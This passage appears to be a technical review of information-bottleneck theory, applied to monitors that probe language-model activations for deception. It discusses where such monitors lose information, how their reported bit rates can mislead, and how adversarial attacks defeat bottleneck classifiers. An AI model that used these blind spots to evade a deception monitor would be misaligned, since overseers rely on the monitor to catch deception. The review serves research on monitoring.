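At w = 0 all four outputs coincide, so the output carries no information about the input. At w = 0.1 they lie many noise widths apart, so the output identifies the input and carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At w = 1 the outputs for −3 and −1 differ by only 0.0027, about a quarter of σ. The noise hides most of that difference, which leaves three distinguishable groups with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, or about 1.5 bits. At w = 3 the outputs for the whole first class have merged. The remaining 0.81 bits are the entropy of the label, so by this measure the neuron retains information only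 about the label.

The information falls because inputs of the same class move together, which Goldfeld and colleagues call clustering. In their training run, the information dropped twice, at about epochs 1,000 and 10,000. When they increased the noise enough, the curve no longer fell, because the three outputs of the first class overlapped from the start and the information could only rise as the two classes separated. Whether the same movement of points looks like compression therefore depends on the noise level σ.

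The full 2017 network behaved the same way. With tanh units and σ = 0.005, the information in a three-unit layer rose until epoch 28 as the points spread out. Around epoch 80 the points began to cluster and the information dropped, and later the saturating units pushed them into opposite corners of the cube of possible outputs. At σ = 0.01 the points still clustered, but the compression was very mild. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal prevented saturation and removed both the clusters and the compression.

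Saturation was only one cause of clustering. A linear version of the network also compressed, because it projected the points into fewer dimensions, where they formed groups. Goldfeld and colleagues also constructed a two-neuron network with leaky ReLUs that compressed. The results support Saxe and colleagues on generalization. The test loss of the network that compressed began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two of its layers were still compressing. The test loss did not rise in the network with the orthonormality penalty.

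Goldfeld and colleagues then computed the old binned quantity for these noisy networks, with bins ten times as wide as σ. Its values differed from the true information, but it rose and fell at the same times. They concluded that the 2017 curves had tracked clustering. Binning did not measure I(X;T) in a noiseless network, but it reflected a real change in how the activations were arranged.

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, extends this reading to kernel estimates, where the kernel width plays the same role as the bin width. A binned estimate can also depend on the number of units, since a narrow layer has fewer bins available. Geiger cites a network in which a layer of 2 units seemed to hold less information about the input than the 12-unit layer after it, which is impossible for the true mutual information. Studies that use different estimators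 measure different quantities under the same name, so their results cannot directly confirm or contradict each other.

### Rounding during training

Adding noise changes a network, and the information in its layers still has to be estimated. In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen and colleagues avoided this estimate by rounding every activation to one of 2⁸ = 256 evenly spaced values and passing the rounded value to the next layer during training. Because the rounding is part of the network, each layer has a finite number of states. On the 12-bit task, they could run all 4,096 inputs and count the states exactly.

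They trained 50 networks with each activation function for 8,000 epochs, and 20 more on MNIST. The MNIST networks narrowed from 16 units to 8, 4 and finally 2. This is where the information fell:

| Network | Output layer | Last hidden layer | Earlier hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, 12-bit task | yes | yes | almost constant |
| ReLU, 12-bit task | yes | no | no, or very little |
| ReLU, MNIST with a two-unit layer | yes | slightly | slightly |

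These results partly support both sides. Bins added after training cannot explain the fall in information in the last tanh layer, so the 2017 compression was not purely an artefact. But most of the tanh network's hidden layers did not compress, and the ReLU result on the 12-bit task agrees with Saxe and colleagues' result. Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledge that they had hoped to settle the controversy but could not, because the answer depends on the network.

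The results from larger networks matter more for monitoring. The MNIST network with the two-unit layer reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but their hidden layers kept the maximum possible information throughout, even with 8-bit activations. The networks could therefore perform well without their hidden layers discarding any information. With 4-bit activations on the 12-bit task, the curves looked more like the old binned ones, but the networks also fitted the data less well. This suggests that coarse binning had removed differences that the original networks needed.

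Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, studied the most extreme case of rounding, networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. They trained 375 of these networks on four datasets and analyzed only layers narrow enough to estimate mutual information reliably. About 800 samples are enough for layers of up to seven binary units, and 10,000 for up to ten. In wider layers, nearly every sample produces its own pattern of outputs, so whatever the network does, the estimated mutual information between input and layer approaches log₂ N, where N is the number of samples.

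In a large majority of the experiments with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the information ended at least 25% below its peak. In one MNIST network, the information in the last hidden layer ended slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer's activations had collapsed to about one pattern for each of the ten digits. No choice of bins could have produced this clustering by class. But compression was not consistently associated with better accuracy, and the relationship varied with the task, the architecture and the amount of weight decay.

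### What a sample can certify

Exact counting works for 4,096 inputs, but nobody can run all possible prompts through a language model. An overseer who wants assurance that a layer retains at least k bits needs a lower bound computed from a sample. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that such a bound is always small. Consider any method that turns N samples into a number and that, for every possible distribution, stays below the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. If N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% the method returns no more than

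2 ln N + 5 nats

For a million samples, this limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. The term ln N alone is 13.8 nats, or 20 bits. Even if the true value is 500 bits, the method can certify at most about 47. The limit grows so slowly that certifying 240 bits, the most that fifteen 16-bit numbers can hold, would take about 10³⁵ samples.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose that none of the N samples occurs twice. The source may have an enormous number of possible values, or only a few hundred times N², which would also make repeats unlikely. These two sources cannot be distinguished from the sample, and the smaller one has an entropy of at most 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that must be reliable for every distribution therefore cannot guarantee an entropy above that limit. The same limit applies to mutual information, which cannot exceed entropy.

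An estimator can avoid the limit by making assumptions about the distribution or by giving up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos tested one that gives up the guarantee. It fits one probability model to a variable alone and another to the variable given its partner, then subtracts the second entropy from the first. On artificial Gaussian data with true mutual information of 106.3 nats, it returned about 104.2, while an estimator capped at the logarithm of its batch size returned 4.85. The uncapped estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound, and its accuracy on activations would depend on how well the fitted models describe them.

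The limit does not restrict two kinds of claim. The first is an upper bound on entropy, which is much easier to obtain because the average length of a code for the data provides one. The sampling error of that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if no item can have an extremely long code. In a rounded network without noise, I(X;T) equals the entropy of T, so a developer can certify that a layer holds at most k bits. The second concerns information about a yes-or-no label, which never exceeds 1 bit. McAllester and Stratos's ceiling is far above 1 bit even for a few hundred samples, so their theorem does not prevent an overseer from certifying that a monitor has, say, half a bit of information about deception.

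### What "retains k bits" has to specify

Suppose a developer reports that layer 15 of a model retains 12 bits. The overseer first needs to know what the bits are about, since 12 bits about the prompt may include nothing about whether the answer is deceptive. The number also depends on the set of inputs. For example, a layer that gives each input its own activation vector retains 12 bits on 4,096 equally likely prompts and 13.3 bits on 10,000.

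The developer must also state the noise or rounding used in the measurement, which has to match the noise or rounding in the activations the monitor reads. The claim should include the estimation method, the number of samples, and whether the result is a lower bound, an upper bound or an estimate without a guarantee.

Finally, a probe may extract less information than an ideal decoder could, and mutual information assumes an ideal decoder. Spiridonov and colleagues tested how much this matters in simple examples where they could compute the mutual information directly. They measured how well a decoder could reconstruct a layer's input. When the decoder was optimal, this measure ranked the examples in almost the same order as the mutual information did (a rank correlation of 0.97), but the agreement was weaker when they restricted the decoder. Anyone reporting a figure for a monitor should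 therefore name the probe used to obtain it.

An overseer could check, for example, the claim that a logistic probe on activations rounded to 8 bits obtains at least 0.5 bits of information about whether an answer is deceptive. The claim would be based on a test with 2,000 held-out answers, half of them deceptive, and would hold with 95% confidence for answers from the same source.

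## Evidence on compression in large language models

Deception monitors are used on models with millions of times as many weights as the 2017 network. The evidence on compression at that scale seems to conflict. Measurements throughout training suggest that language models discard information about their input, but probes of late layers, and even of outputs, can recover many details that the task did not need.

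### OLMo2 during training

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, studied OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers also released checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved during training. They ran the versions with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 10,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. To estimate the information in a layer, they took these steps:

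1. They scaled each token's activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction mattered.
2. They compared it with 100 random directions and turned the similarities into 100 weights that sum to one, with the closest direction getting the most weight.
3. They averaged these weights over all tokens and computed the entropy of the average.
4. They did the same separately for each label, such as each distinct token, and subtracted the average of those entropies from the first one.

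This estimates I(X;T) when the label is the current token and I(T;Y) when the label is the next token. Conklin and colleagues also used labels of two, three and four tokens. They averaged the results over layers and divided by the logarithm of 100, so every value lies between 0 and 1.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the current token and information about the next token both rose early in training. When the prediction error began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady. This resembles the two phases of the 2017 experiment. With labels of three or four tokens, however, both quantities fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest that preceding and following text are too similar for a model to compress one without the other.

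The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The smallest model went through the first phase, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from what Conklin and colleagues call the bound on optimal compression. They concluded that a model may need a certain size to compress its data. But in their results for Pythia, an older model family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Both were trained on only about 7.5% as much text as the smallest OLMo2 model, so the amount of data relative to the model's size may matter more than size alone.

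Most of the measured information was about local context (the current token and the three before it). The smallest OLMo2 model held more information about the current token and less about its context than the two larger ones. Longer contexts repeat too rarely to measure this way, so any information about them is part of an unexplained remainder. That remainder could matter for oversight, because whether an answer is deceptive may depend on an instruction hundreds of tokens earlier.

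Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models. The ratio of I(T;Y) to I(X;T) correlated at 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, but at only 0.07 with the score on the one that tests instruction following. Information about which of two responses people preferred predicted the average score better, with a correlation of 0.76. The models differ in many other ways, so these correlations don't show that compression improves performance.

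### Whether the estimator escapes the objections to binning

The estimator uses only directions, so it avoids the objection that it depends on the scale of the activations. Conklin and colleagues also found the same two phases when they used 50 reference directions instead of 100, and when they used two other datasets.

The more basic objection still applies, because the estimate equals the mutual information between a label and a reference direction drawn at random according to the weights, and the network makes no such draw. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the activation almost surely identifies the text, so the true information about the current token cannot fall during training. The highest estimate among the finished models was 0.15, or about 1 bit out of a possible 6.6. A falling estimate means that the activations of different tokens point in more similar directions, which is the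 clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues described. Conklin and colleagues claim only to measure a quantity that is useful for comparisons, not the true entropy.

The measure is also coarse. Shifting a vector of 4,096 numbers by 1% of its length changes a typical weight by only about 3%, though a linear probe may separate shifted from unshifted vectors perfectly.

Computing the true limit was intractable for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens, so Conklin and colleagues used the line where I(X;T) equals I(T;Y) as the bound instead. They justify this line by the data processing inequality, which requires that T depend on Y only through X. This condition holds if X is the entire preceding text, but not if X is only the current token, because T also reflects earlier tokens that help to predict the next one. A model close to the line is therefore not necessarily close to optimal compression.

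### Details that the task did not need

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether an image contained a blue sphere. Some images were computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, and others were photographs. An ideal bottleneck for such a question would keep at most one bit. The researchers then trained linear probes to read other details of the images from the models' activations and logits (the scores a model gives to each possible next token).

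The table gives the probes' accuracy for Llama-3.2-11B, averaged so that each possible answer counts equally. The first four rows concern the object in the question.

| Detail | Guessing | Activations, best layer | "Yes" and "no" logits | About 80 logits | 500–600 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Shape | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Material | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
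| Size | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Person in a photograph | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The best layer was usually an intermediate one, but the last layer did about as well. The two logits that decide the answer carried almost none of these details, while a few hundred logits carried nearly as much as the activations. Every question mentioned the object's shape and often another property, so the model needed some of this information. The last row is a cleaner test because none of its questions were about people.

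Probes on the same model's activations were less accurate for the color, size, material and shape of background objects, scoring between 0.56 and 0.85, where guessing gives 0.50. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe accuracy on background details as near the ceiling, which these figures do not support. When they simulated a commercial interface that exposes only the top 20 logits, accuracy on the person test fell to 0.58.

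Residual connections help explain why so much information survives. In a plain network, each layer's output replaces its input, whereas a transformer layer adds an update f(x) to a running vector x, called the residual stream. Information stays in the stream unless an update cancels it. If two different vectors x and x′ led to the same output, f(x) − f(x′) would equal x′ − x, so the updates would be exactly as far apart as the vectors. This is impossible if f always brings vectors closer together, so such a layer loses no information. Trained layers need not meet that condition, but adding an update still makes information harder to erase than replacing the input does.

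Another obstacle, according to Fedzechkina and colleagues, is that the bottleneck defines relevance by a fixed target, but a general-purpose model has no single target. For example, a user who asks about a sphere may next ask the model to describe the whole scene.

These findings are compatible with the OLMo2 curves, because activations can cluster by the next token and still differ slightly along directions that a trained probe can find. A monitor is a trained probe, so the probe results are better evidence of what it could detect than the OLMo2 estimates are.

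### Input recoverability

Input recoverability is the share of the variance in a layer's input that a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the input)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average. Spiridonov and colleagues reconstructed each layer's input, not the original image, so a low value in the last layer of their image networks shows only how much that layer drops, not the network's total loss.

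A layer's width relative to the variety in its input predicted recoverability more consistently than its depth. In the image network ResNet50, four layers each turn patches of 1,152 numbers into 128 numbers. Recoverability was 0.85 in one of these layers, where about 450 directions accounted for 98% of the variation in the patches, but only 0.38 in another, where it took about 970. Layers with more outputs than the number of directions needed to account for 98% of their input's variation lost almost nothing, regardless of depth.

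Training made a smaller difference. Across 13 networks, recoverability averaged over layers was between 0.10 lower and 0.04 higher with trained weights than with random weights, and it was lower in ten of them. Some of these losses also reflect the decoder's limits, since wider decoders recovered more from narrow layers.

These numbers do not apply directly to language models. A language model's residual stream has the same width at every layer, so it does not narrow in the way that explains most of the loss in image networks.

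### A bottleneck based on synergy

Westphal and colleagues tried to repair the theory by replacing the term that can become infinite. Their version rests on synergy, the information that several inputs provide only in combination. Suppose Y is 1 when two random bits differ and 0 when they match. Neither bit alone says anything about Y, but together they determine it. For N inputs, they define synergy as

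Syn = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [I(Xᵢ;Y) + I(X₋ᵢ;Y)]

where Xᵢ is one input and X₋ᵢ is all the others. The two-bit example has a synergy of 1 bit. If Y simply copies the first bit, the synergy is zero.

The generalized bottleneck rewards information that the network's predictions give about the labels. It penalizes information that individual inputs, or all inputs but one, give about correct predictions. When Westphal and colleagues estimated these terms by binning, they found compression with all five activation functions they tried. In ResNets, though, the pattern disappeared when they used either of their other two estimators.

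Their main theorem is that the original bottleneck objective is never greater than the generalized one. It holds when the network is deterministic and predicts every training label correctly. The predictions are then the same as the labels, so the generalized objective depends only on the data and has the same value for every such network, whatever its hidden layers do. The theorem therefore can't show that one of these networks compresses more or generalizes better than another.

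The evidence on generalization comes from an experiment with ResNets of eight depths, trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. Networks with more synergy between the image and these random changes had a smaller gap between training and test performance (a correlation of −0.79). A further limitation for monitors is that the framework's formula contains only inputs, predictions and labels, so it does not measure what layer 15 retains.

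### Compression from neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in classifier training. The activations of training examples from the same class converge toward their class average. The class averages become equally distant from one another and separated by equal angles, and the weights of the final layer align with these averages. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) derives compression from the convergence within classes.

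They scale the activations of the last hidden layer so that the longest has length 1, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to make the information finite. They then prove that

I(X;T) − I(T;Y) ≤ V / (2σ²) nats

V is the average squared distance between an activation and its class average, over all possible inputs. The left side is the information about the input beyond the label. With σ = 0.01, a drop in V from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the bound from 50 nats to 0.5, or from 72 bits to 0.7. The proof uses the fact that the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. The bound holds for any network, but it depends on the chosen noise and grows to infinity as σ approaches zero.

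Two further theorems connect this result to training. The first bounds the difference between V on the training set and V on new data. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per class, but it also includes the product of the layers' weight norms, which can be large.

The second gives a time by which gradient descent fits the training data and a time by which V becomes small on that data:

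- fitting: about (1/η) log(1/ε₁) steps
- collapse: about (1/(λη)) log(1/ε₂) steps

In these expressions, η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and ε₁ and ε₂ set how small the training loss and V must become. With λ = 0.01 and equal targets, the second time is about 100 times the first. Sakamoto and Sato use this difference to explain both why compression comes late and why some networks suddenly generalize long after fitting their training data (grokking). But the theorem gives only upper bounds on these times, so it does not rule out an earlier collapse.

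The timing theorem also needs strong assumptions. The network must minimize squared error with weight decay, start from suitable initial weights, and have at least as many units in its first layer as there are training examples. From the third layer on, no layer may be wider than the one before it. The slope of the activation function must never come arbitrarily close to zero, which excludes tanh and the ordinary ReLU, although a smooth function can approximate the ReLU closely.

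Sakamoto and Sato's main experiments used ReLU networks on MNIST. Stronger weight decay made both V and the estimated surplus information fall earlier. Some of the information estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so the trend is more credible than the values.

A language model typically sees most of its training text only once and never fits it perfectly. The timing theorem therefore doesn't explain the OLMo2 curves, even though both involve clustering.

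### Consequences for a monitor

If a model has discarded a distinction by layer 25, no monitor that reads only layer 25 can recover it. Neural collapse could cause this. A language model's training label is the next token, so an honest and a deceptive answer that continue with the same token have the same label. With complete collapse, they would also have the same activation in the last hidden layer, and a monitor there could not tell them apart. The monitor's designer can train probes at several layers and choose one where the distinction is still readable. A later layer helps only if the information remains in the activations of other tokens, from which attention can copy it back.

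Evidence from large models more often suggests that the model keeps nearly all the information rather than compressing it. In that case, the monitor alone does the compression from 4,096 numbers to 15. Evidence that OLMo2 compresses text for next-token prediction gives no reason to think that those 15 numbers preserve signs of deception. Showing that they do requires comparing the compressed probe with the full one on held-out deception, including kinds not used to choose the directions.

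A shorter vector can still contain unwanted information. In the photograph test, a few hundred logits were enough to detect a person nobody had asked about. If a designer says that compression removes a spurious cue, such as the topic of an answer, a second probe can test this by trying to predict the topic from the compressed vector. Success would refute the claim, but failure would not prove it, because information can be present but hard to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes this point about the input text in GPT-2's activations.

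## The variational bottleneck: what its penalty bounds

If the monitored model keeps nearly all the information about its input, the monitor has to compress it. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) trains the monitor to do this and gives designers a number of bits to report. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) developed the method for image classifiers in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, and it was later used in monitors such as VIB-Probe and InfoRM. This number of bits is an upper bound on the information in the monitor's code. It can be far above the true value, and it applies only while the monitor keeps adding the noise used in training.

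### From the objective to a loss

Let V be the activations a monitor reads, Z the code it computes from them and Y the label. The aim is to maximize

I(Z;Y) − β I(V;Z)

Neither term is practical to compute for thousands of continuous activations. Alemi and colleagues replaced both with bounds, using three components:

- The encoder p(z|v) turns activations into a random code. For each number in the code, a network computes a mean μ(v) and a standard deviation σ(v), and the code is z = μ(v) + σ(v)·ε, where ε is fresh standard normal noise.
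- The decoder q(y|z) estimates the probability of each label from the code. It can be as simple as a logistic regression.
- The prior r(z) is a fixed distribution that does not depend on the input, here a standard normal for each number.

The bound on I(Z;Y) comes from the decoder. This information equals H(Y) − H(Y|Z), and H(Y|Z) depends on the true label probabilities given the code, which nobody knows. Any decoder that deviates from them has a worse log-likelihood on average, so

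I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|z)

If honest and deceptive answers are equally common and the decoder always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bit. The 0.15 is the decoder's average log loss, which has to be computed on held-out answers.

The bound on I(V;Z) comes from the prior. Let p(z) be the distribution of codes pooled over all inputs. The information is the average KL divergence from p(z|v) to p(z), but computing p(z) would require running the encoder on every possible input. Alemi and colleagues used r(z) in its place. To see the effect, split the logarithm in two:

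log [p(z|v) / r(z)] = log [p(z|v) / p(z)] + log [p(z) / r(z)]

Averaged over inputs and codes, the left-hand side becomes the penalty, or rate, and the right-hand side becomes the true information plus a KL divergence:

rate = I(V;Z) + D(p(z) ‖ r(z))

The last term is the gap between the rate and I(V;Z). It is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if the pooled codes follow the prior exactly. The rate is therefore at least I(V;Z). *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) proves this inequality line by line, and *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) credits the decomposition to Hoffman and Johnson.

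Training then minimizes, over N labelled examples,

(1/N) Σ [ −log q(yₙ|zₙ) + β D(p(z|vₙ) ‖ r(z)) ]

The first part of the objective is the usual classification loss, computed from a noisy code. With a standard normal prior, each number in the code adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats to the KL divergence. The distribution of the noise ε does not depend on the network's weights, so gradient descent can adjust μ and σ directly.

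### A rate of 3.3 bits for one bit of information

Suppose V has only two equally likely values. The encoder gives one a mean of +2 and the other a mean of −2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rate is the same for each:

½(4 + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) = 2.32 nats, or 3.34 bits

V has an entropy of 1 bit, so no code can hold more than 1 bit about it. This code holds almost exactly 1 bit because the two bell curves barely overlap. The other 2.34 bits are slack, because the pooled codes form two narrow peaks while the prior has a single peak at zero. The table shows how the rate changes with the position and spread of the codes.

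| Means of the two codes | Standard deviation | Rate (bits) | True information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 0.5 | 3.34 | 1.00 |
| +12 and +8 | 0.5 | 75.48 | 1.00 |
| +1 and −1 | 0.25 | 2.05 | 1.00 |
| +0.9 and −0.9 | 0.44 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding 10 to every code raises the rate from 3.34 to 75.48 bits, and halving every code lowers it to 2.05. A decoder can undo either change, so the codes still carry the same information. If the rate falls during training, the monitor may be discarding information or may only be moving its codes closer to the prior.

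A better prior tightens the bound. For the codes at +2 and −2, the best single normal distribution has a variance of 4.25 and gives a rate of 2.04 bits. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* notes that the unique best prior is p(z) itself. Here p(z) is a mixture of two normal distributions, and using it as the prior lowers the rate to the true 1 bit.

The conditional entropy bottleneck, a later variant, learns a separate prior for each label. Its penalty bounds I(V;Z|Y), the information the code holds about the activations beyond what the label provides. In the two-input example, this penalty can be zero if one input is honest and the other deceptive. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) reports that the variant compared favorably with the VIB in experiments by the variant's developer, possibly because it does not force the codes toward a standard normal distribution.

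### Forty-five bits per image

One experiment by Alemi and colleagues closely resembles a probe on frozen activations. They took 1,536 activations per image from the second-to-last layer of a trained image network. They then trained new classifiers on these activations to recognize the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Rate |
|---|---|---|
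| No noisy code | 78.75% | not applicable |
| Noisy code, β = 0 | 78.87% | over 10,000 bits |
| Noisy code, β = 0.01 | 80.12% | about 45 bits |

The penalty raised accuracy by more than a percentage point, though the original network did slightly better, at 80.4%. On MNIST, a network trained with the VIB made 113 errors on the 10,000 test images, compared with 138 for the same kind of network trained without it. A competing method that penalizes overconfident predictions made 117 errors in its developers' own tests. Alemi and colleagues' description of the VIB as "a decent regularizer in and of itself" fits these results.

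They also described the 45 bits as the information the code holds about an image, but 45 bits is the rate. In a set of one million images, the identity of an image has an entropy of at most log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. If the rate on such a set is 45 bits, at least 25 of them are slack, and with β = 0 nearly all of the 10,000 bits are slack. The 20-bit limit does not apply to the unlimited variety of images outside the set, and for those the rate alone is not enough to determine how much of it is real information.

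A low rate supports a firmer conclusion than a high one because the true information cannot exceed the rate. On MNIST, the error rose sharply once β exceeded about 0.01. Alemi and colleagues explained this by the information falling below log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which is too little to tell ten equally common digits apart. A rate below 3.3 bits would prove that the information was too low. Similarly, a deception monitor with a rate of 0.5 bits cannot be perfect if honest and deceptive answers are equally common.

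### When the monitor drops the noise

Noise changes an answer's score from run to run, so an operator may prefer to use only the mean μ(v) in deployment. The rate then applies to the noisy code, which the monitor no longer uses.

Suppose V is a single standard normal activation, and the encoder has mean 0.6v and standard deviation 0.8. The pooled codes have variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so they match the prior exactly and the slack is zero. The rate and the true information are both 0.32 bit. Without the noise, the code is 0.6v, which identifies v exactly. Its information is infinite in theory and limited on a computer only by the precision of the stored number. The monitor's flags might hardly change, but the stored code could reveal far more about the activations than the reported 0.32 bit.

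Even the effect on the flags is uncertain. Alemi and colleagues found that setting σ to zero made no noticeable difference in tests on deliberately misleading images. Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) repeated part of this work on MNIST in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* and got different results with and without noise.

Averaging over several noisy codes weakens the bound without removing it. Alemi and colleagues drew 12 codes per image for many of their tests and averaged the predictions. Twelve independent codes can together hold up to 12 times the information of one. In the example with a single activation, 12 codes hold 1.48 bits and one holds 0.32. Reusing the same random draw for every answer removes the bound entirely, because the code is then a fixed function of the activations again.

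### Infinite, flat and blind to geometry

Without noise, gradient descent can't optimize the exact bottleneck objective. With continuous inputs, I(V;Z) is infinite for almost all weights. Amjad and Geiger show that with a finite training set, I(V;Z) is finite but changes only when an adjustment of the weights gives two examples the same code or separates two that shared one. Otherwise the objective's gradient is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change the weights.

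The exact objective also ignores how easily a classifier can use the code, as Amjad and Geiger's example with four groups of inputs showed. It does not favor robustness either. In another of their examples, two networks give the same output for every input in the data, but between those inputs one network's output changes gradually and the other's jumps. The objective has the same value for both, although a little noise in the input is more likely to cause errors in the network whose output jumps.

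The VIB avoids these problems because it departs from the exact objective. Its noise keeps the information finite and favors codes that are far enough apart to remain distinguishable. Its rate depends on where the codes lie, as the example with halved codes shows, so penalizing the rate favors compact arrangements. Amjad and Geiger therefore argue that the successes of the VIB and similar methods come at least partly from these changes rather than from the bottleneck principle. They suggest that designers might do better to optimize the geometry directly, for example by rewarding tight, well-separated clusters. They also point to reversible networks, which lose no information in any layer and still matched the best classifiers of the time.

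Their argument explains how the VIB could work even if the bottleneck theory is wrong. But it relies on other researchers' experiments, which do not separate the effect of the noise from that of the penalty.

### When the input determines the label

In *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) identified a problem that arises whenever the input determines the label. Adding noise to the code does not solve it. Most training sets, including a typical one for deception, meet this condition because each answer occurs once and has one label.

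Any code then obeys two limits: I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(V;Z), and it cannot exceed H(Y). For β between 0 and 1, it follows that

I(Z;Y) − β I(V;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y)

A code that copies the label reaches this maximum at every such β. For a label of 1 bit, the copy scores 0.9 at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 0.5, whereas a code with half a bit of information about the label scores at most 0.45 and 0.25. A designer who raises β to compress the code gradually would therefore keep getting the copy. At β = 1, every code that holds only information about the label ties for best, and above 1 the best code is empty. A few noisy labels barely change this, because the best codes remain close to the copy.

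As a remedy, Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the compression term:

I(Z;Y) − β I(V;Z)²

For a code that holds r bits about the label and nothing else, the squared-penalty objective equals r − βr², which peaks at r = 1/(2β). With a 1-bit label, the peak is at half a bit when β = 1 and a quarter of a bit when β = 2.

They tested both objectives on MNIST with a noisy code of two numbers. The ordinary objective produced only three solutions: no compression, one cluster per digit, or a single cluster for everything. The switch to a single cluster came at β ≈ 0.45 instead of 1, probably because of practical details of optimization. With the squared objective, the number of clusters fell from ten at β = 0.05 to six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. But the clusters had no evident meaning. In one run at β = 0.5, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits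 shared the third, while other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently.

Squaring makes the amount of compression adjustable, but it does not make the compressed code useful. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that a code can be optimal at any level of compression by copying the label with some probability and otherwise returning a constant. Consider two monitors for a 1-bit label. The first gives the correct label for a random half of the answers and a blank for the rest. The second always gives a label, but flips it at random 11% of the time. Both carry half a bit of information about the label and nothing else about the activations, so both objectives rate them equally. An operator would prefer the first, because it is never wrong when it gives a label and people can review the blanks, whereas the second doesn't show which of its labels are wrong.

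These results concern the exact objective, and the VIB behaves differently in practice. In the MNIST tests by Alemi and colleagues, the rate was about 100 bits at β = 0.001 and about 10 bits at β = 0.01, although the optimum under the exact objective is 3.3 bits at both settings. The gradual change must come from the Gaussian encoder, the prior or imperfect training. A smooth curve like this is not evidence that a monitor discards irrelevant information first.

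The same reasoning limits the 2017 theory of deep networks. In a plain layered network that classifies every training example correctly, each layer must keep all the information about those examples' labels. Deeper layers can discard more information about the input, but not by giving up information about the label, which is the tradeoff Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had suggested.

### The robustness results of 2016

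Much of the VIB's early appeal came from tests with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker changes slightly to cause an error. On MNIST, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to 0%, while VIB networks did significantly better over a broad range of β. Alemi and colleagues explained that each image maps to a distribution of codes, so small changes are less likely to pass through the bottleneck. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy gave much the same explanation in their 2020 tutorial.

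On ImageNet, the attacker tried to make networks classify 30 images as soccer balls, all of which they had classified correctly before. This always worked on the networks without a bottleneck. The VIB network classified only 17 of the altered images as soccer balls, but it misclassified the other 13 as something else. The paper counts those 13 as resisted attacks, which gives its reported resistance rate of 43.3%. The changes to the images also had to be larger with the VIB, averaging 43.27 in size compared with 6.45 for the same network without it. A monitor that can only label answers honest or deceptive would gain nothing from this kind of resistance, because any error on a deceptive answer labels it honest.

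Some of the robustness on MNIST remained as β approached zero, where the penalty has no effect. Alemi and colleagues attributed this to the mathematical form of their encoder and decoder, which supports Amjad and Geiger's view that compression was not the only cause.

Korshunova and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated the robustness of bottleneck models. Many attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find a damaging change, but the gradients of these models give poor directions, a problem known as gradient obfuscation. One sign of this was that accuracy stayed above 10%, the rate expected from guessing, when the attacker could change each pixel by half its range. Changes that large can turn every image solid gray, so no classifier should do better than guess. When they restarted a stronger attack from many random points, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, the accuracy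 of the VIB networks fell to zero.

Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, were less clear. The strongest combination of attacks reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to 0%, while the accuracy of networks with the conditional entropy bottleneck varied widely between random initializations and reached 15.8% at best. Korshunova and colleagues called their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks give any real advantage over undefended networks.

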